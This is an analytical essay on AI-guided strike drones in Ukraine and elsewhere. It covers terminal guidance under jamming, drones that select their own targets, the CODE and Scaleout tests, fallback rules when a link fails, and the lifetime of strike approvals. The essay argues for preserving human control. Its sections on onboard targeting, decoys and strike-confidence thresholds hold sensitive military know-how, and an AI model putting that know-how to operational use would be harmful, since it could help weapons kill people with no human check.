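Terminal guidance starts when the operator marks a target on the screen. The onboard software stores the target's appearance and looks for the closest match in each new camera frame. If the match drifts left in the frame, the software steers left. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that this kind of machine vision can stay locked onto a moving target.

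Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th RAID unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, said in August 2026 that a considerable part of Ukraine's modern drones can lock onto a target. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) summarises his interview with Business Insider. He gave the example of the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates with its operator through a Starlink terminal. The signal can disappear during sharp turns or a steep dive, even without jamming, and the software then finishes the attack by itself. Zhluktenko stressed that the operator still makes the final choice of target, and that Ukrainian drones are not fully autonomous weapons.

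There is direct evidence that terminal guidance works. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reports that Russian forces intercepted video from a Ukrainian FPV drone that showed it continuing towards its target after losing the signal. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike from 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes another strike from about 20 kilometres, by a unit of the Khartiia Brigade, in which the drone stayed locked on its target although the link was unreliable. These are individual successes, chosen by people who like the technology. A fair test would compare many attacks on similar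 targets with the guidance switched on and off.

Even so, the technique has spread quickly. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* quotes the Institute for the Study of War as concluding in 2025 that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. By November that year, Ukraine was using dozens of targeting systems and had installed some of them in thousands of drones.

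By mid-2026 the same method was helping Ukraine strike far behind the front. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports attacks on trucks, fuel tankers, railway wagons and ships up to 150 miles (240 kilometres) away. Ukraine's defence ministry says the AI takes over only as the drone approaches its target, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). The ministry says it is used because satellite navigation is subject to interference and air defences make predictable routes dangerous.

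The ministry has also said that new technology can automate up to 95 per cent of the work of intercepting an enemy drone, leaving the operator only to designate the target. That figure measures how much of the process is automated, not how often interceptions succeed. Interceptors attack drones in the air, so a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander than it would be in a strike on a street.

Terminal guidance needs only inexpensive hardware. A computer the size of a credit card, similar to the Raspberry Pi 4 sold to hobbyists, is powerful enough, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The study adds that terminal guidance defeats jammers guarding the target and overcomes the problem of terrain blocking the signal.

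The greater loss is in human control. The operator has to mark the target before the link fails, and the further from the target the jamming starts, the less the operator can see. With a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide, a drone's camera shows a vehicle 2.3 metres high as at least 13 pixels high only within about 57 metres. Thirteen pixels is the Johnson threshold for identifying the vehicle half the time. At 200 metres the vehicle is less than four pixels high, so the operator can tell that something is there but not what it is. A lens with a 30-degree field of view extends the identification distance to about 210 metres, but shows much less of the vehicle's surroundings.

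Once the link has failed, the operator can neither call off the attack nor notice if the software has switched to a similar vehicle.

### Drones without an antenna

Ukrainian officials say Russia has built drones that can pick targets without an operator. The best known is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, according to Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, but the evidence for that description is mixed.

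DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American chip company Nvidia that can run image recognition, inside the V2U. The drone used it to compare its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain, so it could navigate when jamming blocked GPS. Navigation alone could explain the computer's presence. Russia tested target selection on the V2U for several months before May 2026, but on some flights a person chose the objective and the software handled only the last stretch. A wrecked V2U does not necessarily show which of these methods it was using.

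The evidence is stronger for a version of the Molniya. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who was advising Ukraine's defence minister, reported that one that had attacked a Ukrainian site carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) quotes him as saying that investigators had earlier found the same arrangement in the V2U, which he believes Russia uses to train its neural network.

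On 6 July a Molniya drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team believe operators programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, where its software was supposed to select the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It had no link, so nobody could have steered it away.

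Each piece of evidence from the Molniya wreckage has a limit:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody chose or approved a target during the flight | The drones could have flown to fixed coordinates |
| A Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse pictures on board | The computer could have served only for navigation |
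| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by landmarks | Navigation does not require the drone to select a target |
| Code for recognising targets such as propane tanks | The software could find and attack these objects | The code does not prove what it selected on this flight |

Together, these findings are good evidence that the drone selected targets by itself. Without an antenna, no operator could mark a target on the screen, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need software to recognise propane tanks. The main weakness is that the officials and experts who examined the code were Ukrainian, and so belong to one side in the war. Journalists from The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the journalists' article shows no debris from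 the fatal crash.

A computer alone is much weaker evidence. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia uses the same Nvidia computers in several types of strike weapon. Ukraine's military intelligence service found one in the new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile and wrote only that it "may indicate" the use of AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026).

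Even the Zaporizhzhia drone involved a human choice, since a person sent it to that gas station. Whoever chose the site did so before launch and could not see who was there when the drone arrived. Someone could argue that the tanks at one site are a "specific target group" selected by an operator, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

Ukraine has also tried removing the operator. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said that ten of its quadcopters went to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator Mode", in which they would attack everything they found in a given area, with no video or other connection to the operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes the deployment as the first time fully autonomous drones killed people. The company has not repeated the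 trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The account comes from the supplier, and because the drones sent back no video, any record of what they hit would have to come from another source. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said more recently that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

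### Why some Ukrainian experts doubt full autonomy

Several Ukrainian specialists think that operators will remain necessary, partly for military reasons. The analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko said in InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that he does not expect the operator to disappear in the short or even medium term. An operator can guide a drone to the target area and let it search from there. If the drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could cause it to attack friendly troops or civilians.

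Oleksii Hetman, another military analyst, described the software as a complex calculating system that compares the camera image with stored examples and adjusts the motors or rudders. It does not understand a situation the way an operator does. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, said her company's software can recognise a target and guide a weapon to it after a long loss of communication. She still wants a human to make the final decision.

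Terekh has a commercial interest in presenting her products as responsible, and Kovalenko's objection would weaken if navigation became more reliable. But their views fit what Zhluktenko says about drones in service. Valle (2026) similarly concludes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that jamming is forcing Ukraine to put AI in its drones, but that people still fly them to the target and that full autonomy, even if possible, is hardly desirable militarily.

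### Does jamming drive people out of the decision?

If a weapon cannot reach its operator for approval, an army must either give up the strike or let the software decide. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN apply this argument to Russia's long-range weapons. They say that hitting distant moving targets under human control requires a satellite network such as Starlink or a complicated chain of relays. Without either, an army can attack only places whose coordinates it already knows, unless its weapons find their own targets. Molfar and AIN consider this the reason Russia is working towards full autonomy. They add that large numbers of cheap weapons can make up for software that is wrong a quarter of the time, though this is true only when the errors waste drones, not when they hit civilians.

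But Russia is also improving its links, as its mesh-equipped drones over Kyiv show. Besides jamming, armies have reasons to remove the operator that would remain even if every link worked perfectly. A drone that sends no signals is harder for Ukrainian radio reconnaissance to detect. Pilots have become prime targets, so an army saves lives if it needs fewer of them near the front. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics says autonomous functions also let one operator control more drones, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

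The other interpretation is that jamming leads armies to look for better links or to make the human decision earlier. Most of the evidence from Ukraine fits this better. The National Guard kept the pilot in control until impact when it moved from radio to cable. With terminal guidance, a person still makes the decision, but seconds or minutes earlier. Modern War Institute proposes making some decisions earlier still, by giving reconnaissance drones a list of targets and search areas before launch. In its example, a drone that finds a listed target flies back towards its operator until it can report, and does not attack.

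Nobody has published the share of strikes in which software chose the target, so any estimate relies on what armies say they use and what investigators find in wreckage. On that evidence, people still choose the targets in the great majority of drone strikes. The drones without antennas are exceptions, though Russia is testing the method on a model it can build cheaply and in large numbers.

Range probably matters more than any general preference for or against autonomy. An army that can afford cable can use it up to a few tens of kilometres. Beyond that, it needs relays or satellites. The pressure to remove the operator is strongest where the army has neither and the target is moving.

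Having the operator choose the target earlier in the flight can also make full autonomy easier to adopt. A drone with terminal guidance already has the camera, computer and software to steer itself into a target. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN say the remaining step to full autonomy no longer depends on new hardware or software. In Russia's tests of the V2U, a person chose the objective on some flights and the software chose it on others. An army that adopts terminal guidance to cope with jamming may therefore later need little more than a decision to stop asking the operator to choose the target.

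## What the weapon should do when the link fails

Once the link fails, nobody can give the weapon new orders, so it follows the fallback behaviour programmed before launch. The options range from making the warhead safe to attacking targets that no operator has seen. A force also has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a failure. A munition set to destroy itself after ten seconds of silence could have blown up during one of the brief Starlink dropouts that Ukrainian units reported in October 2026.

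### Six fallback behaviours

The most restrictive behaviour is to disarm or self-destruct. The weapon needs only a timer and a fuse it can make safe, and does not have to recognise anything. But an explosion over a village can hurt people, and the enemy may recover the electronics and secret keys from a disarmed munition that lands intact. Self-destruction also makes jamming much more valuable to the enemy, because one jammer can destroy every munition whose link it cuts.

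A weapon that returns to base must navigate home, often without GPS, since a force that jams the link may jam satellite navigation too. It also has to save fuel for the return. A drone with an hour's endurance and a target area 20 minutes away can search for 40 minutes on a one-way flight, but only 20 if it has to come back. A straight flight home may lead the enemy to the operator, and a predictable one makes the drone easier to spoof, which is how Iran says it captured the RQ-170.

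Waiting and trying to reconnect makes sense when a hill or a brief fault may have broken the link. The weapon can climb, or fly back to the last place where the link worked. Doing this requires navigation but not target recognition. Meanwhile, the weapon uses up its battery, gunners get more time to shoot at it, and the target may leave.

A weapon can also keep watching without striking, which requires software that can recognise a target and follow it. The British defence company BAE Systems worked on something similar with DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory. Stone's *Comms down?* describes seven test flights over 11 days in which software shared information and assigned tasks among crewed and uncrewed aircraft that had lost part of their communications. The aim was to keep the uncrewed aircraft on their targets while their operators were out of contact. The software could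 work out when and how to shoot, but a BAE manager said it would not release a weapon until a person had checked. The risk of watching is that the software loses the target behind a building and picks up a different vehicle on the other side. When the link returns, the operator may then receive a report that identifies the wrong object as the target with high confidence.

The software needs less judgement to finish an attack that a person has already approved, because that person has identified the target and the weapon only has to stay on it. Many Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance do this. But nobody can call off the attack without the link, so the risk grows with the time between approval and impact.

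The least restrictive option is to let the weapon strike new targets inside an engagement envelope. Its software must then recognise the target, detect people near it and check that the strike stays within the commander's limits. Even a simple geographical limit is hard to enforce without GPS. If the weapon's navigation drifts by 1 per cent of the distance it flies, it may be 300 metres off after 30 kilometres, so a boundary 200 metres from a hospital may not protect it. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, said in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that without a link, the data stored on the drone is the only basis for the strike, while battlefield conditions keep changing.

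### CODE's flights without live direction

In its CODE programme, DARPA tested how far a group of aircraft could get on a commander's earlier instructions. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground, in which up to six real drones flew alongside up to 24 simulated ones. The drones stood in for strike aircraft, and a simulated air-defence network protected their targets.

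A human mission commander gave the group of aircraft its objectives and supervised it at first. The testers then degraded or cut communications and GPS for long periods. The aircraft kept the mission plan, divided the work among themselves, and found and engaged targets without live human direction, including both planned targets and others that appeared only during the test.

In February 2019 six Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft flew four more runs while testers switched virtual targets, threats and countermeasures on and off. DARPA (2019) reported that the group carried out its objectives with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Earlier drones that lost contact had reverted to their last programmed mission, whereas these could change their plans when a new threat appeared. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended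 the software for.

The mission commander had authorised the simulated attacks by setting the objectives, but nobody on the ground could have separately approved attacks on targets that appeared after communications were cut. In CODE's original concept, a supervisor would approve or disapprove the aircraft's recommendations, and in these tests nobody could do that once the link was gone. The tests are good evidence that aircraft can cooperate while cut off. They are weak evidence that the aircraft attack the right targets, because DARPA's announcements give no count of hits, misses or mistaken targets, and virtual targets have none of the clutter that makes real ones hard to identify on camera.

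### The Swedish drone that chose its own target

In January 2026, a small drone over a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga, Sweden, dropped an explosive on a vehicle that the drone's software had selected. Amir (2026) reported the test that September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The software came from Scaleout, a Swedish company that began at Uppsala University. NATO's backing is a place in its innovation accelerator, for which it selected Scaleout in February 2025 (Uppsala University, *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*, 2025).

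Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the drone's small onboard computer searches the camera picture for three kinds of vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radars. The computer uses each vehicle's apparent size to estimate its distance, because a vehicle of known height looks half as tall at twice the distance. It then ranks them with a scoring formula, using criteria such as the type of vehicle, the number of sightings and the software's confidence. The drone goes after the highest-scoring one. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

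The test took place at −18 °C in heavy fog. The computer needed about 30 milliseconds for each picture, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 60 centimetres in that time. The system located its target to within one or two metres by averaging many sightings, and kept pursuing when the target moved or briefly disappeared.

With this method of measuring distance, a wrong identification also causes an error in the distance. If the software mistakes a 3-metre-high truck for a 4-metre-high launcher, it will overestimate the distance by a third and may place the truck on the wrong side of a boundary.

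According to InternetUA's summary of Amir's article, the drone found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, perhaps as a stand-in for one of the three types. People had defined the mission and authorised force within its limits, and one of them pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but never intervened, and nobody approved an attack on that particular vehicle. In the Pentagon's terms, the drone acted as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

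The pilot's connection to the drone worked throughout the test. The software did not need that connection to find and hit the vehicle, which is an achievement for a small drone. But the test did not show what happens when a link fails halfway through an attack, and neither Scaleout nor InternetUA describes any jamming or decoys. One successful strike is also almost no evidence of how often the software would choose the wrong object.

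The company built the system from parts that can run separately, so a force can set the same drone either to report what it finds or to pursue it. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) compares the boundary between an assistant and an autonomous weapon to a slider in a settings menu.

### How sure the weapon has to be

Suppose a right strike earns one point, a wrong strike costs 20 and holding fire scores zero. If the weapon is right with probability *p*, the average value of a strike is

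*p* − 20 × (1 − *p*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than 20/21, so the weapon's confidence has to exceed 95 per cent. The figure of 20 is an illustration, and a commander has to make the moral judgement of what the real figure should be. Giving a wrong strike a weight of 100 instead of 20 would raise the threshold to 99 per cent.

The chance of getting an operator's decision also raises the threshold for striking. If the weapon has an even chance of reconnecting before the target leaves, and the operator would then decide correctly, waiting is worth 0.5 × *p*, so the weapon should strike without operator approval only if its confidence is nearly 98 per cent.

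Pixel Magazine describes a demonstration by Scaleout in which the screen showed an identification probability of 89 per cent and the drone fired automatically. At that probability, a strike is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong strike is no more than about eight times the benefit of a right one. That weighting may be reasonable on an empty test range. The number on the screen is a score that a recogniser calculates from the picture. It may not be a true probability, and a high score can be misleading where real targets are rare.

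A recogniser might catch 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flag only 2 per cent of other objects. If it examines 5,000 objects, 100 of them targets, it will flag 90 targets and 98 of the 4,900 other objects, so only 48 per cent of its 188 alerts will be right. If each correct strike earned one point and each wrong strike lost 20, a weapon that struck on every alert would earn 90 points and lose 1,960.

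The same recogniser does much better or worse in other conditions:

| Conditions | Share of alerts that are real targets |
|---|---|
| One object in 50 is a target | 48% |
| One object in 200 is a target | 18% |
| One in 50 is a target, and the enemy adds one convincing decoy per target | 32% |
| One object in three is a target | 96% |
| One in 50 is a target, but the software wrongly flags only 0.09% of other objects | 95% |
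| One in 50 is a target, and an operator with the same error rates but different mistakes confirms each alert | 98% |

The operator in the last row is no better at recognising targets than the software. The improvement comes from the operator and the software making independent mistakes, so that few objects fool both. A second look by the same software helps much less, because whatever made a bus resemble a launcher in the first picture will probably do so in the next. When jamming cuts the link, the weapon can still recognise targets as well as before, but it loses the check that raised the chance of an alert being correct from 48 to 98 per cent.

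A commander can partly compensate for this by setting a narrow envelope. If one object in three is a target, as might be true on a military airfield, the recogniser meets the threshold on its own. Better software could also meet it in a more crowded area, but proving this would take a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.09 per cent, testers would have to show the software about 3,300 different harmless objects without a false alarm.

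These figures cover only recognition errors. Perfect recognition would not have saved the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because the Russian drone that killed them hit a wall on the way to its target.

### The enemy chooses the moment

The table is based on the assumption that the objects a weapon detects while jammed are a fair sample of what is in the area. An enemy can make this false by switching on the jammer after setting out decoys and moving the real launchers under cover, or while a convoy of buses is passing. A weapon with an excellent record in ordinary conditions may then have to act alone in the conditions it handles worst.

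Decoys are cheap compared with most of what they imitate. Striking an inflatable launcher in an empty field mainly wastes a munition, so it should be treated as a less serious error than hitting a bus. But an enemy who knows that the weapon strikes without an operator's approval could put the decoy beside a house. An operator might see the house and refuse to strike, but software trained only to find launchers would not take the house into account.

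Jamming also stops the weapon from receiving software updates that account for the enemy's new methods of deception. When Scaleout's drones can communicate, they send updates for their recognition software to ground computers, which combine them and send back improved versions. Andreas Hellander, the company's chief executive, told Uppsala University that systems without updates risk losing their relevance "when they are needed most". A drone that has been out of contact for hours is using old software, which may not recognize vehicles the enemy has repainted since.

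### Aircraft, munitions and missile defences

A reusable aircraft that loses its link should usually try to reconnect and, if that fails, return to base. It can carry better navigation equipment than a small munition, and it gives up little by returning because its unused weapons are still available for the next mission. It may first finish an attack that an operator has just approved.

The 95 per cent threshold for a strike still applies to a one-way munition whose battery is running out. The force loses the munition whether or not it strikes, so that loss doesn't affect the choice. Holding fire lets the target survive, but the one point for a correct strike already accounts for that. A sensible sequence is for the munition to hold fire and keep watching for as long as the battery allows, then disarm and come down in an empty area that the commander chose before launch.

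Defences against incoming missiles are different because holding fire can be deadly. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, so there may be no time to restore a link. Suppose stopping a missile gains 100 points, because it saves people on a ship, and firing at a harmless object still loses 20 points. The gun should then fire if the probability that the object is a missile is above about 17 per cent. An incoming missile's speed and course also distinguish it from most other things in the sky, whereas a truck carrying missiles may look much like one carrying furniture.

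That does not justify firing at everything that approaches. If the object could be an airliner, and shooting one down is scored as a loss of 1,000 points, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. A missile defence that loses contact with its operator can reasonably keep firing, but only at objects within tight limits on speed, height and direction. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, similarly argues that a short-range defence facing a mass attack and a loitering munition near civilians need different rules for regaining permission to fire.

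### Can the enemy buy safety with a jammer?

If weapons stand down whenever they lose contact, the enemy can put a jammer next to anything worth protecting. A much cheaper transmitter may then stop the attacker from using expensive munitions, and jamming works better against a more careful attacker. This is the main objection to restrictive fallback behaviour, and Oktenli accepts that an enemy would jam continuously to protect an area this way.

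Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the missing evidence. It may no longer be allowed to attack, but it can still navigate, keep track of a target, move to a better position, relay data or go to an agreed area. It could still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others. Oktenli writes that leaving the weapon's full authority in place does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

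That last point is most convincing when the enemy is also interfering with the weapon's navigation or sensors. If jamming cuts only the link, a supporter of looser rules can reply that the camera and the recogniser still work as well as before. The case for restraint then depends on how much the operator's check was adding. The check adds a great deal in a street where one object in 50 is a target, but it may add little among warships on open sea, in which case standing down would protect the enemy with almost no benefit in return.

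The value of the lesser permissions depends on the target. Suppose a drone finds something 10 kilometres inside a jammed area. At 100 kilometres per hour, it needs six minutes to fly out and report. A bridge, an ammunition depot or a dug-in gun will still be there when the artillery fires, but a mobile launcher may not. Jamming can therefore give the enemy some protection, mainly for targets that move.

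The jammer is easier to attack than what it protects, because it has to transmit to work and other weapons can home in on its signal. A commander might keep jammers on the list of targets that a weapon may attack without contact, since an object that transmits powerful interference on military frequencies is seldom civilian. But the enemy can scatter cheap transmitters as decoys or put a jammer on the roof of an apartment building, and a weapon that follows the signal will not detect the difference unless it also has a camera and software that can recognise the building.

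### Orders given in advance

US Army soldiers who lose contact with headquarters keep fighting, guided by the commander's intent, a short statement of the result the commander wants and the key tasks needed to reach it. It lets them change the plan without asking. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute argues in another article for the Modern War Institute that drones should carry a version of the commander's intent.

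Corbett would translate the key tasks into instructions a machine can follow, and load other useful information, such as the positions of friendly troops, before launch. Language software could extract the tasks from a written order. Existing drones with some autonomy follow a fixed plan and cannot adjust their tasks when the situation changes. Corbett says that the necessary techniques exist, but that no single military drone combines them yet.

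In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes advance control directives, modelled on the documents in which patients set out what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before an operation, people with the proper authority would work with an autonomous system in training and simulation, then agree with experts on what it may do in various situations. Engineers could slow down the simulation of a very fast system so that people could examine each decision, or speed up the simulation of a submarine drone's weeks-long patrol. The directive would work as a contract, and investigators could later compare the system's actions with it.

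Both ideas are attractive because people think better without time pressure. An operator on a jammed link may have ten seconds and a blurred picture, while a commander planning the day before can consult a lawyer, study maps of hospitals and schools, and ask what the recogniser tends to get wrong. Careful limits set in advance may protect people better than a hurried approval. They also leave a record of who took responsibility, which is Devitt's main concern.

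An advance directive cannot replace an approval, because whoever writes it has not seen the object the weapon will hit or who is standing beside it. The directive may specify "missile launchers in this valley", but the weapon must still identify them with a recogniser that is right 48 per cent of the time.

Commander's intent also works for soldiers because they understand the purpose behind a task. Suppose the intent is to stop supplies from reaching the front, and one key task is to destroy trucks on a certain road. If the enemy withdraws and refugees start using the road, a soldier can see that attacking the trucks no longer serves any purpose. A drone that has only the list of tasks will keep attacking them. Corbett recommends specific, closed tasks for this sort of use, and notes that lethal force without explicit human approval remains controversial, especially where the presence of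 civilians makes identification uncertain.

The comparison with medicine has weaknesses too. Patients who write an advance directive accept risks to themselves, while the people near a target have agreed to nothing. A doctor at the bedside can also check whether the directive fits the case, but nobody is with a jammed weapon to do the same. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such contracts, and does not specify the legal or ethical limits each contract would need. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt cites, wants humans to supervise weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, which they cannot do over a dead link.

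Advance directives are easier to justify when they restrict a weapon. A commander can decide the day before that a munition that loses contact may keep searching but not attack, must stay out of a certain town, and should come down in a particular marsh. Mistakes in carrying out these orders can still cause harm, but the orders do not require software to decide whom to kill.

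## How long an approval lasts and when permission should return

An operator approves a strike based on a picture that is already out of date when it reaches the screen. By the time the weapon hits, the target may have driven off, a similar vehicle may have taken its place, or civilians may have approached. A force therefore needs to set an approval lifetime, which is the maximum age of the picture when the weapon strikes. The lifetime has to start when the camera takes the picture, because the scene can change while the picture is being transmitted and while the operator studies it.

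### Adding up the delays

Distance causes little of the delay. Radio waves cover 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres up, takes about a quarter of a second. Through a satellite at 550 kilometres, roughly the height of the Starlink satellites, it takes at least 4 milliseconds.

Real military links can be much slower. The textbook chapter from Kansas State University Libraries quotes James Poss, a retired US Air Force major general, who said in 2017 that Predator pilots routinely dealt with a delay of five to eight seconds when flying by satellite. He blamed encryption and the relaying of commands. The distance to and from a geostationary satellite explains only half a second of that delay, even if the figure covers both sending a command and getting a picture back. Poss was describing pilots' experience, not a measurement,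 and newer networks may be faster.

The table adds up the delays for the loitering munition. It assumes a 12.5 kB snapshot, an operator who needs ten seconds, and a dive of one kilometre at 50 metres per second. The satellite column assumes that Poss's figure covers the extra delay for both the picture and the answer.

| Step | Clear radio link (4 Mbit/s) | Jammed radio link (25 kbit/s) | Satellite link (4 Mbit/s) |
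|---|---|---|---|
| Taking and compressing the picture | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Sending the picture | 0.03 s | 4 s | 0.03 s |
| Human judgement | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Sending the answer | under 0.001 s | 0.008 s | under 0.001 s |
| Extra satellite delay | none | none | 5–8 s |
| Dive | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Age of the picture at impact | 30 s | 34 s | 35–38 s |

The operator's response and the dive account for most of the delay, so a better radio would save only a few seconds. If approvals expired after 30 seconds, a strike approved over the jammed link would be impossible. The munition could instead request approval at 500 metres, which would cut the dive to ten seconds but bring the munition closer to the enemy's jammer and guns.

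Queues add more delay. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*, there are already more targets in Ukraine than operators can review. If three requests reach one operator together, the third waits an extra 20 seconds, and over the jammed link its picture is 54 seconds old at impact.

An approval can also arrive late when a link resends lost messages to improve reliability. *AQUILA* (2025), a design for long-range drone links, resends lost commands until they get through, but doesn't resend lost video frames because they would be out of date. An approval sent this way could reach the weapon long after the operator gave it, and the weapon would have to use the time stamp to reject it.

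### Where the target may have gone

Suppose an outage begins just after the operator approves a strike on a truck, and the munition loses sight of the truck at the same time. At 10 metres per second, the truck can travel 600 metres in 60 seconds. It may then be anywhere in a circle of that radius, an area of about 1.1 square kilometres. Roads narrow this down, but the munition still has to find the truck again.

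The outage may also outlast the jamming. AQUILA defines a "control blackout window" after a link changes, which is the time the radio takes to switch plus the time the two ends take to reconnect. The operator has no control until both steps are finished.

Finding a possible match for a lost target is easier than proving that it is the same one. *AUSLUN* (2026) describes a maritime search system whose drone, after losing sight of a vessel, widens its camera's view and then scans in a spiral around the last known direction. On an empty sea, the first ship it finds is probably the right one. But if there are five similar trucks per square kilometre, the circle contains five to six others on average, and a random choice would be right about one time in six.

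The number of look-alikes grows with the square of the time. If they are scattered at random with density *ρ*, and the target can move at speed *v*, the probability that at least one is inside the circle after time *t* is

1 − e^(−*ρ*π*v*²*t*²).

The relevant speed is how fast the target could move, since a parked launcher can start its engine.

Unbroken tracking removes this limit, but the software can still switch to the wrong vehicle, most likely when two pass close together or the target goes behind a building. If it switches in 2 per cent of these events, the probability that it is still following the right vehicle is 96 per cent after two events and 94 per cent after three. A force that wants 95 per cent confidence could therefore cancel an approval at the third event, however little time has passed.

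Civilians can enter the danger area even when the target is tracked perfectly. If they arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one has entered reaches 5 per cent after 31 seconds. The table compares this time limit with the one for a target that has gone out of sight. The densities and arrival rates are illustrative.

| Target | Similar objects per km² | Time out of sight until a 5% chance of a look-alike | Civilian arrivals | Time until a 5% chance of an arrival |
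|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck near a town, 10 m/s | 5 | 6 s | One every 10 minutes | 31 s |
| Truck in a desert, 10 m/s | 0.1 | 40 s | One a day | 74 minutes |
| Person on a busy street, 1.5 m/s | 500 | 4 s | One a minute | 3 s |
| Ammunition depot on the same street | Does not move | No limit | One a minute | 3 s |

Three seconds is less than the operator needs to look at the picture. So on a busy street, no fixed lifetime is both short enough to protect passers-by and long enough to allow a strike. The operator has to either watch until impact and be able to abort, as the pilot of a fibre-optic drone can, or refuse the strike. In the desert, the approval could safely last several minutes if the munition keeps the truck in view.

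### Cancelling an approval without a link

Once the command link is down, neither the operator nor the commander can cancel an approval unless another aircraft can relay the message. The weapon can cancel it only under conditions programmed beforehand, such as losing track of the target or detecting a person near it. A time limit is the most dependable of these conditions because it needs only a clock.

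In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli applies this principle to any high-stakes action by an autonomous system. The system should pause for a limited time before acting and abort if authorisation does not arrive in that time.

A force could extend the rule into the dive by making the approval lapse unless the operator keeps renewing it. The once-a-second messages that show a link is alive could renew it if the computer sent them only while the operator held down a switch, like the dead man's handle in a train cab. If the munition received no message for ten seconds, it would break off. At 50 metres per second it covers 500 metres in that time, so the operator would lose the power to stop the strike only in the last 500 metres. If the jammer is beside the target, commands also get through most slowly over that stretch.

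An enemy can also save the target by jamming renewals from further out, which makes the munition break off a strike that a person has approved. Where civilians are unlikely to be present, a commander may prefer an approval that lasts until impact.

### Oktenli's rule for recovery

A weapon needs a rule for what it may do when its link returns. In August 2026, again for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli described a munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly does not attack. Then it gets a good position fix, the target track steadies for a few seconds and the link flickers back. If the software restores permission by reversing the steps that removed it, the munition regains full permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold.

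His answer is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." He proposes a process in four parts, which each force would fill in for its own weapons:

1. For each type of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking, list the evidence that must be valid at that moment. Lawyers and commanders review the list before anyone fields the weapon.
2. Remove a permission as soon as its required evidence fails. Restore it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given new input, or some combination of these.
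3. Tie the restored permission to the evidence behind it. If the target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the strike, the permission lapses. Cryptography can enforce part of this by binding an approval to one picture and one track.
4. Have testers attack the recovery rule itself. They should plot what the weapon is allowed to do throughout a jamming attack, and check whether short pulses of interference can switch its permission on and off.

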